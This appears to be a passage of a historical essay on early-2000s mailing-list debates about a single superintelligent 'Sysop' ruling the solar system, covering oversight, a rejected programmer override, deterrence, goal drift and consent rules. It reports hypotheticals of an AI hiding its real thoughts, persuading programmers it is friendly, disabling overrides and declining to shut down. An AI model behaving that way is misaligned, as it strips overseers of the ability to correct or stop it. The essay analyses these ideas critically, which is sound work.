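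Someone who disliked both the treaty and the fight could instead try to run away. When sayke proposed leaving for Alpha Centauri, Yudkowsky replied that leaving Earth would keep him safe from China, but added, "It will not protect you from me." A superintelligence could follow anyone anywhere, and he said even the Andromeda galaxy would not be far enough.

When asked to admit that a neutral enforcer for the uploads was a Sysop under another name, den Otter answered "In a way yes, for the time being anyway", and said the main question was now how intelligent the enforcer should be. He wanted a simple one. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build it, because an AI smart enough to be useful would conclude on its own that it should become smarter.

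### The cost of waiting

Yudkowsky argued that if a Sysop was going to be necessary anyway, delaying it would do harm, because 150,000 people die every day. For readers who didn't care about those people, he added that they might be hit by a truck themselves, or wake up to find that a secret Chinese nanotechnology project had taken their laboratory apart. A government might also ban self-improving AI before anyone finished a Sysop, or the builders might have to switch on untested software with missiles already on the way. He concluded that the builders should work as fast as possible and deploy any Sysop immediately. He thought a seed AI with Sysop instructions was a realistic possibility before 2015, unlike uploading a thousand people at once, but neither happened.

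*Creating Friendly AI* has a more technical argument against delay. Yudkowsky expected increasing computing power to make it steadily easier to build an AI, because brute force can replace understanding, but he saw no obvious reason it should make a Friendly one easier to build. The longer everyone waited, the less skill it would take to build a superintelligence, until somebody might create one by accident. With enough computing power, a project that skipped the work on Friendliness could also finish ahead of those that did it. He thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". He believed a ban would make matters worse by leaving the lead to fringe groups and rogue states.

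In May 2001, Samantha Atkins, another member of the Extropians list, wrote that many people were uncomfortable with a Sysop arriving in the short term. Yudkowsky replied that deliberately slowing the Singularity would help mainly by giving the programmers more time to work with a near-human AI. That could be a considerable benefit, but it has to be weighed against the deaths that would occur during the delay.

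About 150,000 people die each day, or 55 million a year, which is 0.9% of the six billion then alive. Suppose a successful Sysop would stop all these deaths, a failed one would kill everybody, and the chance of success is 30%. Launching today would save 30% of the people now alive, on average. Launching in a year would save slightly fewer people if it succeeded, so the delay is worthwhile if the extra work raises the chance of success by at least about 0.3 percentage points. A 1% yearly risk of a nanotechnological war that kills everyone would roughly double the required increase, to 0.6 points. A year of useful safety work could easily achieve more than that. Although the deaths are a strong argument against wasting time, they give little reason to launch a Sysop that its builders could still make much safer.

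### One draw against many

The Sysop could also turn out bad. If there is a 1% chance of that, there is a 1% chance of losing everything, because nobody else would have the power to oppose it. With a hundred independent superintelligences that each carry the same 1% risk, the chance of at least one aggressor is 63%. A single superintelligence is safer than several at any level of risk, provided that each carries the same risk and one bad one is enough to destroy everyone.

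The argument changes if defence wins. Suppose a hundred polises of equal size each have a 1% chance of becoming a hell. On average, one will, and 1% of the population will suffer. A Sysop with a 1% chance of being equally cruel has the same average result, except that either nobody suffers or everybody does. So the risk of a hell polis favours a single enforcer only if the Sysop is less likely to be cruel than the average polis ruler. Yudkowsky believed it would be, because he thought cruelty came from human evolution and an AI would have no such history. The argument then depends on the AI's character rather than the number of rulers.

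Yudkowsky thought the risk was much higher than 1%. He told den Otter that his 30% estimate of success came "out of thin air", but then defended a range of 10% to 70%. He thought anything above 70% was unjustified because so much was unknowable, and because we see no sign of older civilisations that have come through a Singularity. He said a figure below 10% would require being over 90% sure either that hostile goals would override the AI's instructions or that nobody could give an AI stable goals. This is a mistake, because the two risks combine. If each independently has a 70% chance of ruining the project, the chance of success is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Den Otter accepted the range anyway, and said that anyone facing an operation with those odds would want their cryonics team standing by. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it was still the best chance his actions could affect.

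A Sysop may also not count as one draw. Den Otter argued that the longer it exists, the more opportunities it has to go wrong. If it had one chance in a million of turning bad each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years without doing so. Bone later used similar reasoning about individual people, citing an actuary's estimate that accidents would limit the average life to about 600 years even without disease, old age or violence. Yudkowsky replied to den Otter that a Sysop that hadn't turned on people within a couple of hours never would, because it would settle its basic goals early and then change only tiny details of them. Its yearly risk would then fall so fast that the total risk stayed small. This is plausible if a superintelligence does finish thinking about its basic goals, but neither Yudkowsky nor den Otter had any evidence about whether it would.

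Relying on one superintelligence is safer than relying on many only if the first is at least as trustworthy as the later ones would have been, or so close that the added risk from their number outweighs the difference. It must also remain trustworthy and be able to contain every mind that people create afterwards. The first condition conflicts with the argument for hurrying, because the builders of the first superintelligence would have less experience than anyone who came later, and under the Sysop Scenario the outcome would depend on their attempt alone.

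## The case against giving one system that much power

Critics on the mailing lists mostly accepted that a superintelligence could take control of the solar system, but they doubted that anybody would be safe under it. They had two reasons, which they tended to mix up. The Sysop might have bad motives, either from the start or after a later change, or it might mean well and make a terrible mistake that nobody was strong enough to correct.

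Sandberg had joked in March 1999 that he had played enough *Civilization II*, a computer strategy game, to know how frightening an enlightened despot can be. A player who wants to please the people of one city can send its musketeers to certain death elsewhere, and the citizens will cheer up because they no longer have any boys in the field. The player does this without being corrupt or seeking personal gain, because it is an efficient way to raise the wrong number. Sandberg thought that spreading power among many enlightened despots would reduce the risk but never remove it.

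### Who monitors the Sysop?

In March 2000, Den Otter wrote that a Sysop could decide at any time that "it has better things to do than babysitting the OtterMind", meaning his uploaded self, and could then delete or alter him. He also argued that because the Sysop would have grown out of a human design, some flaw might eventually turn it into almost anything, "including a vicious death star". He asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" Everyone else would be less intelligent than the Sysop and could act only through its commands, so nobody could stop it.

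He pressed the same point with the example of a government chip that corrected people's behaviour. If people would reject the chip as a violation of their rights, he asked, why would extra intelligence make a Sysop acceptable? Yudkowsky objected to the chip only because humans would run it, and humans "have evolved to be corruptible". He thought an omniscient AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after human women.

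The evolutionary argument is that a chief who used his position to take extra wives and feed his own children first would leave more descendants than one who didn't, so people today inherit a tendency to abuse power when they get it. A seed AI has no such ancestors, and Yudkowsky told den Otter that an AI was as likely to favour "some quark somewhere" as itself. Den Otter had suggested that some form of corruption might be inevitable in a very advanced mind, which would explain why we see no superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. Yudkowsky saw no more reason to believe this than that the AI would inevitably come to think it was a chicken.

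This is a good answer to the claim that power corrupts every kind of mind, but an AI can be dangerous without being corrupt. Den Otter argued that any fully rational mind would want control over its surroundings, because control improves its chances of survival. Yudkowsky answered that an AI whose goal was to protect humans could not sensibly destroy them to achieve it. He made the same point to sayke: "Munching on the humans" to get the resources to make them happy "is not valid logic even for SHRDLU", a program from around 1970 that moved toy blocks. That is correct as long as the AI keeps its goal, but Den Otter replied that he was worried about an AI that had dropped its original instructions, through a glitch or for some reason nobody yet understood. Wiping out humanity might then be a sensible step towards its new goal.

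Den Otter was right about this, and Yudkowsky's later view is much closer to his. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky argued that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would also try to gain control of resources, persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and hide its real thoughts until it was almost certain of winning. It would not need an evolved lust for power to do any of this. The important question is therefore whether the programmers can give the AI the right goal and make it last, and the history of human corruption is little help in answering it.

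Even an AI with no selfish motives might decide that people should die. In March 2000 Yudkowsky believed that a mind above some level of intelligence could see which moral decisions were objectively correct, if any were. He called the rules he proposed for the Sysop "suggestions", a default in case the AI failed to discover different motivations, so they might not protect people if the AI concluded that morality required their death. Den Otter said it would be "fat comfort" to lower life forms if the superintelligences all agreed to take them apart. Yudkowsky replied that if he and den Otter were superintelligent and a third, objective mind decided that they needed killing, the two of them would agree and commit suicide.

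### The missing override

Yudkowsky considered a "programmer override", which would let the builders step in if the Sysop went wrong. He rejected it because he thought "the social anxiety generated by planning to include such an override" would do more harm than leaving it out. The programmers would have to get the AI right the first time, which to him meant making it tolerate flaws, since they could not expect to avoid them all. Den Otter answered, "So the Sysop is God", and hoped that Murphy's Law didn't apply too much to writing AIs. Yudkowsky called intelligence "the force that opposes Murphy's Law", and expected a self-improving AI to learn to overcome programming errors and even hardware faults.

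He did not explain whose anxiety he meant or what harm it would do. He estimated that the Sysop had about a 70% chance of failing. If an override rescued humanity in only one of every hundred failures, it would raise the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, or 42 million lives on average in a population of six billion. The anxiety would have to do great harm to outweigh that.

Yudkowsky could have given better reasons against an override. His argument about human corruption implies that one would be dangerous, since whoever held it could give orders to the most powerful thing in existence. It also might not work. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he told designers to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force, and a hostile superintelligence would presumably disable the override or talk the programmers out of using it. An override is much more useful against honest mistakes, because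 an AI that means well and knows it might be wrong has a reason to let people stop it.

Den Otter also proposed a Sysop that would retire. It would upload everyone, bring them to roughly the same level of development, and then shut itself down or merge with them. Yudkowsky had considered a similar idea, a pause in which the AI would upload humanity and give people a couple of thousand subjective millennia before it went on improving itself. He was willing to "waste a few objective hours" on this if it made people less anxious, but he doubted that the AI would stop, because it would not yet know whether stopping was right and could always become a little smarter first to find out. He thought any instruction was stable only if the AI would come up with it again after somebody removed it. By that standard, an override or a retirement date could last only if the AI agreed with it.

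If nobody can correct the Sysop after it starts, other people have to find any mistakes while the programmers are still building it. In September 2000, Samantha Atkins complained that the institute planned to work in private, and asked why Yudkowsky and "your nerds" thought they didn't need "the eyeballs of other nerds outside your cabal". She considered this more arrogant than creating the AI. Yudkowsky had already given up on an open-source project because he saw too many ways for it to go wrong. He may have been right that publishing the work would help careless competitors, but secrecy also removed a check that didn't depend on the AI's goodwill.

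### Deterrence instead of an overseer

Sayke thought mutually assured destruction was a cleverer idea than a Sysop. Superintelligences that deterred one another would also answer den Otter's question about who does the monitoring. Yudkowsky replied that deterrence wouldn't work for nanotechnology and "sure won't work for Minds". He told den Otter that the danger of a first strike was only part of the problem, because superintelligences would operate at the extremes of what was possible, "with no balancing factors". Den Otter conceded that deterrence might not be very stable, but said the same of "superintelligent, evolving Sysops".

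Yudkowsky tried to settle the matter by comparing the 30% chance he gave a Sysop with the 0.1% he gave each person who uploaded without one. He told the list's readers to forget their instincts and "Think like an AI". Sayke answered with his own figures, 70% for uploading and no more than 0.1% for a Sysop. He admitted he had made them up and asked where Yudkowsky had got his.

The 30% was a guess too. The 0.1% comes from assuming that a thousand equal minds fight until one is left. Deterrence is supposed to prevent that fight, so the figure isn't evidence against deterrence. Yudkowsky also told sayke that a thousand people probably couldn't become superintelligent at the same pace. This is a better objection, because deterrence would fail if one of them got far enough ahead.

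He also accused sayke of treating the Sysop as a rival agent rather than "an awesomely powerful tool", and called the distinction "essentially subjective". Later in the same email he refused to let sayke act as the peace treaty himself, because "You're an agent, not a tool". If the distinction is subjective, it can't show that the Sysop is safe to trust and sayke isn't. A better reason for preferring the AI would be that its builders had designed its goals, though they would have to be sure those goals would survive its self-improvement.

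Deterrence restrains a superintelligence with bad motives only if it wants to survive and expects the others to retaliate. Mistakes could make deterrence more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and luckily the officer on duty didn't believe the warning. Superintelligences might make fewer such errors, but they would have much less time to recover from one. Deterrence also does little to protect people who can't strike back, including anyone who chose not to become a superintelligence.

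### EarthWeb

In September 2000, Alex Future Bokov suggested that a network of people might protect the world well enough without a superintelligence. He called it EarthWeb, after a novel by Marc Stiegler, and imagined something like Slashdot (a website where readers rated one another's comments) combined with eBay, online commerce and email, which would develop into an entity of its own. Bokov agreed that a superintelligence could do everything EarthWeb could, but argued that EarthWeb would be easier to build, would be "by definition friendly to human goals", and might be enough to prevent a technological disaster.

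In *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Yudkowsky (2000) was fairly complimentary at first, writing that such a network could combine thousands of flashes of genius from different people into sequences of thought that no individual could produce. Each flash would still have to fit inside one human mind, so the network would be more than human but less than a superintelligence. He thought its main difficulty would be acting on its ideas. It would have to devise a plan, invent the technology to carry it out, and make sure that people used it for that purpose. He expected the last step to be hardest for something so public and dispersed. He suspected that the network's best idea would be "Hey, let's go build an AI!"

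He also had doubts about how it would make decisions. Stiegler's version used idea futures, a scheme associated with the economist Robin Hanson in which people bet on which claims will turn out to be true. Good judges win money, so their bets count for more in the next round. Yudkowsky pointed out that this takes many rounds of similar questions with clear answers, and there would be no series of past superintelligences to practise on. Nobody could collect on a winning bet that an AI will kill everyone. Until good judges had won enough money, a prejudiced majority could also keep the prices wrong.

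Bokov didn't see why enforcement should be harder for EarthWeb. If someone wrote an operating system for matter, he argued, it would carry out its operator's will whether the operator was one AI or all of humanity working through markets and reputations. Yudkowsky replied that the operating system he had in mind would itself need to be superintelligent. He thought one written by humans would be easy to break into: "The first woodpecker that came along would wind up with root permissions", meaning complete control. He would not trust a planet full of people with that much power anyway, because "even benevolent humans, including myself, are just not that smart".

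Yudkowsky rejected Bokov's idea that the Earthweb would be friendly by definition. He answered that "the Earthweb is only as friendly as it is smart", and that it might make stupid mistakes, especially the first time it considered an emotional issue. He was right to reject the definition, because majorities have often wanted to mistreat minorities, and a network that faithfully carried out the majority's wishes would help them do it.

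But his slogan can't be true of minds in general, since his own case for a Sysop includes an "evil aggressor AI" that is superintelligent and unfriendly. A superintelligent guardian would make fewer mistakes than EarthWeb if its builders had got its motives right, but its intelligence wouldn't give it good motives. EarthWeb has the advantage on motives, because it consists of people, most of whom want people to survive.

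Samantha Atkins made a similar point four days later. She thought an intelligence that linked people together would be more likely to understand and sympathise with them, and that such an intelligence could include software for fast or highly logical decisions. With an AI, she wrote, "you only know what goes in at the beginning". Yudkowsky had called superintelligence "solid" and EarthWeb "air and shadow by comparision". She didn't know how he could say this with a straight face when all he had was theory, good intentions and optimism. She had a point, because he was comparing a real population, which often failed, to an imagined superintelligence that worked.

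### Sandberg's third option

In August 2001, a thread about stem cells drifted to whether a libertarian society could exist. Brian Atkins didn't want to spend his life protecting himself from everyone who had nanotechnology and AI, and he asked, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?"

Sandberg replied that "Stable states are dead states". He proposed "an eternally growing selforganised critical state", in which disasters would happen but countermeasures would emerge, and society would keep changing. The idea of a self-organised critical state comes from physics, where the usual example is a sandpile. As grains drop onto it, the pile steepens until it stays close to collapse, with many small avalanches and a few large ones. Sandberg had already proposed a similar state as a goal for society in *The meta-invisible hand*, an email from 1997, and left how to reach it as an exercise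 for students. A remark from October 2001, in a discussion unrelated to the Sysop, suggests the kind of defences he preferred. He described an immune system as "distributed, pervasive and adaptive" and thought that society could protect itself in a similar way.

The sandpile is also a reason to worry about Sandberg's third option, because avalanches in a sandpile have no typical size. Suppose that disasters at least ten times as large are a tenth as common. Then for every 6,000 disasters that kill a million people or more, about one would kill six billion or more, which was everybody in 2001. A society that keeps growing and spreading out might put some people beyond the reach of any one disaster, but Sandberg hadn't shown that anyone would survive, and Yudkowsky thought nobody could outrun a hostile superintelligence. Brian Atkins dismissed "gambling" as an alternative, and added that he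 wouldn't like it even if a small catastrophe killed only 100,000 people.

His criticisms of the Sysop were stronger. He expected it to fall into a "Gödel-like trap", because some threats might be undecidable: no finite amount of computing could show whether they were dangerous. The Sysop would have to either let some of these through or confine people to the small range of technologies and cultures it could check. Brian Atkins asked for an example, and said the Sysop could simulate anything it came across to find out what it did, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop.

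Mathematics supports Sandberg on the general point. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* explains that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that the same is true of deciding whether a program has some particular property. Simulation does not get around this, because a million years without harm would show only that the program had been harmless so far. A real computer has limited memory, so in principle the Sysop could check every state it might reach, but a program with only 300 bits of memory can have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

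The theorem is much less of an obstacle with any particular program, though. People can prove that some programs are safe, and the Sysop could let the others run while checking every command they sent to the outside world. It could stop the man with the laser when he tried to fire at his neighbour's house, without knowing everything he would ever do. This would work badly for harms that can't be detected from a command, such as advice that starts a war fifty years later, or suffering inside the program itself. Neither of them mentioned another problem with simulating a person to find out what he would do. A detailed enough simulation is a citizen too, and Yudkowsky had said that a Sysop would not let people create minds and then discard them.

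Sandberg also thought the Sysop might run into something lethal while looking for threats, and that people would then die who might have survived if they had been free to spread out. Brian Atkins replied that the Sysop would "WARN everyone it could". A warning would help only if people had somewhere to go, and Yudkowsky had said that even starships would consist of matter the Sysop controlled, so a fault in the Sysop could reach people there too. This is probably the hardest case for the scenario's defenders, because everybody dies even though the Sysop means well throughout.

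Sandberg also objected to how much information a Sysop would need. He wrote that enlightened despots "make bad rulers because they cannot exist", since no human could know everyone's preferences accurately. An AI that did know them would have to process about as much information as the rest of society put together, and become more complex whenever something else did. Either the Sysop would limit growth, or society would end up using most of its resources to monitor itself.

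Eugene Leitl, the impatient reader in the EarthWeb thread, had made a related complaint in September 2000, that picking the best future for a whole society would take an impossible amount of computing. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted a Sysop to be friendly while preserving individual rights, not to create the best of all possible worlds. This reduces the problem, because a Sysop can often just ask people whether they consent, without having to know what they like, as a ruler trying to make them happy would.

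Brian Atkins replied to Sandberg that the Sysop needed to be only as intelligent as the most complex individual under it. Once it had examined something new, it could keep the "recipe", and it could send copies of itself to different places as society spread. He expected supervision to be a steady overhead, like electricity or government. If supervising ten units of computing takes one unit, the Sysop uses about 9% of the total, however large society becomes. It would use most of the total only if supervision took more computing than the activity it supervised.

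It might become that demanding, because people can work together. Six billion people can form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and many more groups of three or more. The Sysop could ignore most of these groups, but some would be working together, and a group can be more capable than its cleverest member. Brian Atkins himself had worried about groups ganging up on one person, and they could also gang up on a Sysop no smarter than the smartest person it supervised.

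Leitl had also asked what would happen if parts of the Sysop were light years apart and one disagreed with another's decision. Yudkowsky expected this no more than he expected different parts to "come up with different laws of arithmetic". Their goals may agree, but they would not all have the same information. A copy at Alpha Centauri, about 4.4 light years away, would wait nearly nine years for a reply from a copy near the Sun, and until then the two could make incompatible decisions even if their goals were identical.

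Sandberg admitted that his own proposal was "complex, messy and hard to analyse in detail". He thought this put it at an unfair disadvantage, since the Sysop was easy to describe only because its enormous complexity was hidden inside the system. Brian Atkins replied that elegant ideas are sometimes better, and that he and Sandberg had an equal burden of proof. Atkins compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. The comparison leaves out that the Constitution divides power between institutions that can check one another, and lets people amend it.

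### Drift, and whether people could leave

Fehlinger had asked in March 2001 what would happen if the Sysop changed. To out-think any group of clients who might conspire against it as they grew in number or intelligence, it would have to keep enhancing itself, perhaps forever. He worried that over so long a time it might mutate in some unforeseen way and need "a mid-Eternity course correction". He was reminded of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills members of its crew. He also mentioned Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which simulated humans expect to live forever in a world called Elysium. Intelligent creatures that evolve there work out a theory of physics with no place for the humans, and Elysium falls apart.

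Yudkowsky's answer was that the Sysop would be willing to give up the role if a catastrophe showed that the arrangement had failed, though he found a catastrophe like the one in Egan's novel "totally implausible". This answer is reasonable if the Sysop is still Friendly and has kept its judgement, but Fehlinger was asking about a Sysop that had itself changed. A Sysop with new goals might see no reason to resign, and one that had become, in his words, "a little dotty" might not realise it.

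Yudkowsky had earlier told den Otter that anyone who survived the first few hours would be "safe forever". That answer does apply to bad motives, because a hostile Sysop would have nothing to gain by pretending once its machines had covered the planet. Den Otter objected that those hours might be thousands or even millions of years for the Sysop, which was plenty of time for it to mutate. This could also be reassuring, because a Sysop that stayed friendly for a million subjective years would have passed a long test.

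If the risk stayed constant, a Sysop that stayed good for its first two hours could still turn bad later. Suppose it experiences a million years every two hours and has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning bad in each subjective year. It would have a 99.9% chance of getting through the first two hours, but only about a 1% chance of lasting a calendar year. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop's goals to settle early enough to avoid this, but Fehlinger had given a reason to expect the Sysop to keep changing.

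Fehlinger then asked whether a person could create a separate universe and leave the Sysop behind, whether two friends could go together, and whether everyone could go by unanimous agreement. Yudkowsky replied that people could leave after a catastrophe but didn't say whether they could in ordinary times. Earlier that day, Worley had written that he would rather live free at the risk of destruction than safe in a cage. The rule about consent would seem to let him leave if he risked only himself. But he could create new minds in a separate universe and torture them, and Yudkowsky wanted a Sysop partly to prevent that. By this reasoning, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive would not be enough, because the possible victims would not exist yet.

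In August, a list member who called himself Reason asked what would stop a group from using its freedom to dismantle the Sysop and set up a system with no freedom at all. He thought only force could. Brian Atkins agreed that the Sysop would stop the group, but said the only coercion would come from the group's attempt to coerce others. He added that people could still get rid of the Sysop if they convinced it that this was "the most Friendly action". Persuasion might work on a well-meaning Sysop that had its facts wrong, but it would not work on one with bad motives, or on one that sincerely misunderstood Friendliness and would judge the argument by that mistaken standard.

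## Whether "no one may violate another's volition" can be made into a rule

Even if the Sysop is loyal, never changes its goals, and is as competent as its defenders hoped, it still needs to know what to prevent. In August 2001 Brian Atkins made this sound simple when he wrote that everyone under a Sysop would be "ABSOLUTELY FREE", except that they couldn't mess with anyone who didn't want to be messed with. To apply this rule, the Sysop must decide who has a volition (still meaning what someone wills for himself or herself) and what counts as violating it. It must also decide how much risk people may impose on each other, and what happens when two people want incompatible things from something they share.

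### Whose volition counts

Among other things, the Sysop would stop people from creating AIs on their home computers that they could torment. Some programs are easy to classify. A game character that screams when shot is a recording and a few lines of code, while a full simulation of a human brain is a person by Yudkowsky's account. Other programs are harder to classify. One with the mind of a mouse might suffer but be unable to understand a request for consent, and another might fully understand the request but feel nothing.

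Egan's polis grants citizenship when a mind becomes aware of itself, which might leave the mouse unprotected. Yudkowsky wrote of fulfilling the requests of "sentient" beings, and sentience usually means the ability to feel. In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that he didn't understand conscious experience "and neither do you". He thought an ordinary computer could be truly intelligent but suspected that no ordinary computation could produce conscious experience, and he admitted he might be the only person who believed both. If he was right, an AI on a home computer could have plans and wishes but no feelings. He didn't say whether having a volition requires feeling or only wanting, so it is unclear whether the rule would protect such an AI from its owner.

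When Corwin proposed an experiment that would hurt and then erase simulated people, Yudkowsky asked how Corwin would like to discover that he was a character in someone's imagination and therefore had no rights. A simulated human could ask the same question, so it's hard to justify treating one differently from us. This is a good argument for protecting minds like ours, but it is weaker for minds too simple to ask the question.

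The Sysop could be cautious and protect anything that might be a person. But if it protects programs that each have a 1% chance of being a person, about 99 out of 100 of them won't be. Protecting them would also use up resources, because whoever creates a citizen has to give it a Minimum Living Space.

### What counts as consent

Yudkowsky had a standing challenge for people to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop wouldn't allow. Bradbury suggested creating a made-to-order conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours. Her built-in memories would include having given informed consent to this. Yudkowsky replied, "Probably child abuse, but I'm not sure". He said it looked "blazingly evil", but there might be a loophole, or it might even be entirely unproblematic.

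The case of the false memory is easy to decide because she never gave the consent she remembers. Suppose Bradbury instead built her to want to die after a day. Her wish would be real, and Yudkowsky thought probably nobody should interfere with someone who chooses death. He had also suggested that it might be illegal to build a compulsion to die into a copy of oneself. But anyone who designs a mind has to give it some desires, so the Sysop would need a way to distinguish a compulsion from a desire that is part of the mind's personality.

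Yudkowsky suggested a loophole. Somewhere on Earth there might be a woman who had already concluded, without coercion or false beliefs, that she wouldn't mind being copied, altered, used and destroyed if it made someone else a little happy. Bradbury could then borrow a copy of her, change the copy to suit himself, and erase it whenever he liked. Yudkowsky thought there would be nothing wrong with this, even if people today might find it horrifying.

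This works only if the original woman can consent for the copy. Yudkowsky held elsewhere that a new mind is an independent citizen from the moment it exists, so the copy should be able to change her mind in the twenty-third hour. Bradbury's alterations might also remove the attitude that made her suitable.

Nine hours earlier, Yudkowsky had set a stricter standard. He imagined somebody who wanted to live as the heroine of the TV series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, with her personality and memories. That person would have to remember enough of the outside world to give "continuous informed consent", because the real Buffy wouldn't agree to be stuck in her horrible world. He made an exception for a simulated person who was the sort to consent to being wholly unaware of the truth, and who would be willing to take his true memories back afterwards. Yudkowsky thought he might be that sort of person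 himself, if there were a good enough reason.

This exception requires the Sysop to predict what someone would say if he knew the facts, and to act on that prediction, rather than just check whether he said yes. The "false beliefs" standard also requires the Sysop to make a judgment. Everyone has some false beliefs, so if any of them could invalidate consent, nobody could ever consent to anything. The Sysop must therefore decide which false beliefs matter. It must also decide whether a superintelligent neighbour who talks a man out of his share of the solar system, using only true statements, has violated his volition.

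A person's current wishes can also conflict with his earlier ones. Yudkowsky had asked why the mad citizen in *Diaspora* didn't authorise help in advance. Suppose he did, but refuses it now that he is mad. The Sysop must then override either his current refusal or the wishes he had when he was sane. Human doctors face the same problem, and they can't solve it by asking the patient.

### Permissions and wishes

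In December 2001 Yudkowsky mentioned two reasons why nobody might be able to hurt another person without consent. The Sysop might predict that an act would violate someone's volition, or the low-level rules of a "Unix Reality" might not permit the physical interaction. Unix operating systems give each file an owner and settings that control who may read or change it. A similar rule for matter would be much easier to program, because the system would check who owns a thing without working out what anybody wants.

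But physical contact is a poor guide to harm. A rule against all unauthorised interactions would stop a man's lamp from shining on his neighbour's wall and his voice from carrying into her room. A rule that exempted light and sound would also allow a blinding beam or an unbearable noise. Somebody would have to set the system's limits on brightness and volume by deciding what people can reasonably object to.

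### Accidents and other people's risks

Most dangerous acts carry only a risk of hurting someone. In July 2001 the list member called Reason wrote that any risk at all of his ceasing to exist was unacceptable. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that all risk is undesirable but some risks are necessary, for example because they reduce other risks. This is sensible advice for a person choosing for himself, but if Reason doesn't consent to even the smallest risk from his neighbours, a strict rule about volition would let him forbid nearly everything they do.

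So the Sysop needs a limit on risk that is above zero. If it allowed actions with a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, and six billion people each did ten such things a day, they would kill about 60,000 people daily. Keeping the deaths below one a day would require a limit of about one in 60 billion. The right number can't be derived from the idea of volition. It depends on how much people value safety compared with whatever they would have to give up.

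Jeff Bone and Brian Atkins argued about risk on SL4 that December. Bone said the actuary's 600-year average meant that accidents would kill almost everyone by the age of 1,200. With a constant yearly risk, about 14% would still be alive at that age. He concluded that a fatal accident was practically certain over an endless life, and that trying to eliminate involuntary risk was "quixotic and perhaps irrational".

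Atkins didn't see why preventing 99.999% of bad things was an unworthy goal, and thought that preventing even 10% would be worth doing. He was right about both. If the actuary's figure is correct, preventing 10% of fatal accidents would raise the average life from 600 years to about 667, and preventing 99.999% would raise it to 60 million. Bone agreed that the goal was noble, and had no objection in principle to a Sysop that reduced risk within a limited scope. That removes much of the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide how far to reduce risk and what to give up for it.

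Bone's earthquake example is an objection to the AI's wider duty to try to prevent involuntary death. An earthquake can't break the rule about volition, because that rule covers only what people do to each other.

Atkins said that if the Sysop couldn't make people safe, it would probably tell them so and let them decide what to do. Bone replied that a useful warning must come early, which would require very detailed simulation, and that physics limits how accurate a simulation can be. More computing power might not help much. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, starting with measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

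Atkins's better answer about earthquakes was that a superintelligence could probably prevent them, so it wouldn't have to predict them. Bone then listed dangers that might be beyond its control, including a nearby supernova and a large cloud of dark matter. He admitted that most of his list was probably fantasy, but thought there must be classes of risk that nobody had considered.

Atkins's policy of informing people works well when each can choose separately. After a warning about a supernova, some could leave and others could stay. Their choices might also depend on what they had to lose. Bone wondered how much physical death would matter to someone with a backup, who might lose only an hour of memory in an accident that would end a pedestrian's life.

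It doesn't work for another danger on Bone's list, a particle accelerator experiment that makes the vacuum of space collapse into a different state. Suppose a physicist wants to run such an experiment with her own matter, with a one in a trillion chance of destroying everything. She can consent for herself, but nobody else can opt out. If the Sysop requires everyone's permission, a single person can stop her, and if it doesn't, it exposes people to a risk they have refused. The expected loss would be 0.006 lives in a population of six billion but 1,000 lives in a population of a quadrillion, so an experiment that seemed acceptable in 2001 might not be acceptable later.

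Bone also argued that there is always a trade-off between safety and liberty. He was writing three months after the attacks of 11 September, and said that security fears were already affecting civil liberties. A Sysop would avoid much of this trade-off by blocking only the harmful uses of things, as with the laser. It couldn't do this with the accelerator, because once the vacuum began to collapse it would be too late to stop it. The Sysop would have to either ban the experiment or accept the risk on everyone's behalf.

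### Things people share

In the same exchange, Atkins said that a Sysop was meant to create "the most perfect universe possible" within the laws of physics. Bone answered that this was underdefined and perhaps impossible to define in a way everyone would accept. Yudkowsky had told Leitl that he had no such aim, but in *Creating Friendly AI* he wrote that he expected the best of all possible worlds, within the limits of physics and individual rights. Bone's objection is strong because people want things for the universe as a whole as well as for themselves. One person may want every planet turned into homes for new minds, while another may want most planets left alone.

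Dividing up the solar system would settle many quarrels in advance, since each person could do what they liked with their own part. But some things are hard to divide. Suppose the uploads surround the Sun with computers, built from their own matter, to collect all its light. They don't touch anything on Earth, but the pedestrians freeze. Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so the uploads could leave a gap and lose almost nothing. Nearly everybody would say they should, because the pedestrians' loss is so much greater than the uploads' gain. Both groups have a volition, and the Sysop has to compare what is at stake for each.

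Yudkowsky hoped that many moral disputes would turn out to be about facts. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fought over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately wanted fewer accidents, so a Friendly AI could settle the matter by finding out which side was safer. He invented the planet because he couldn't think of any interesting issue that people had argued entirely in such terms.

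Yudkowsky illustrated fairness with two children and a candy bar. One wants all of it and the other wants to split it evenly. Giving the first child three-quarters would be a compromise, but it wouldn't be fair. Yudkowsky proposed to settle the most basic questions of fairness by a majority of humanity, counting the tendencies that humans share. If 95% think an equal split is fair, and each of the other 5% thinks he himself should get the entire solar system, the selfish views largely cancel out because each favors a different person.

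This is a good way to deal with greed. It is less convincing when the minority isn't selfish, as with people who want to leave the other planets alone and would gain nothing from it. They all want the same thing, so their wishes don't cancel out. Letting the majority win anyway may be reasonable, but the Sysop is then enforcing the majority's view against other people's volition.

### From the rule to the judge

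Emlyn had objected that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid, and the wording of the standing challenge made this problem worse. The challenge was to name something people *should* be able to do, but if the Sysop always decides correctly, people shouldn't do anything it forbids. Bone later called the whole argument for Friendliness tautological for a similar reason.

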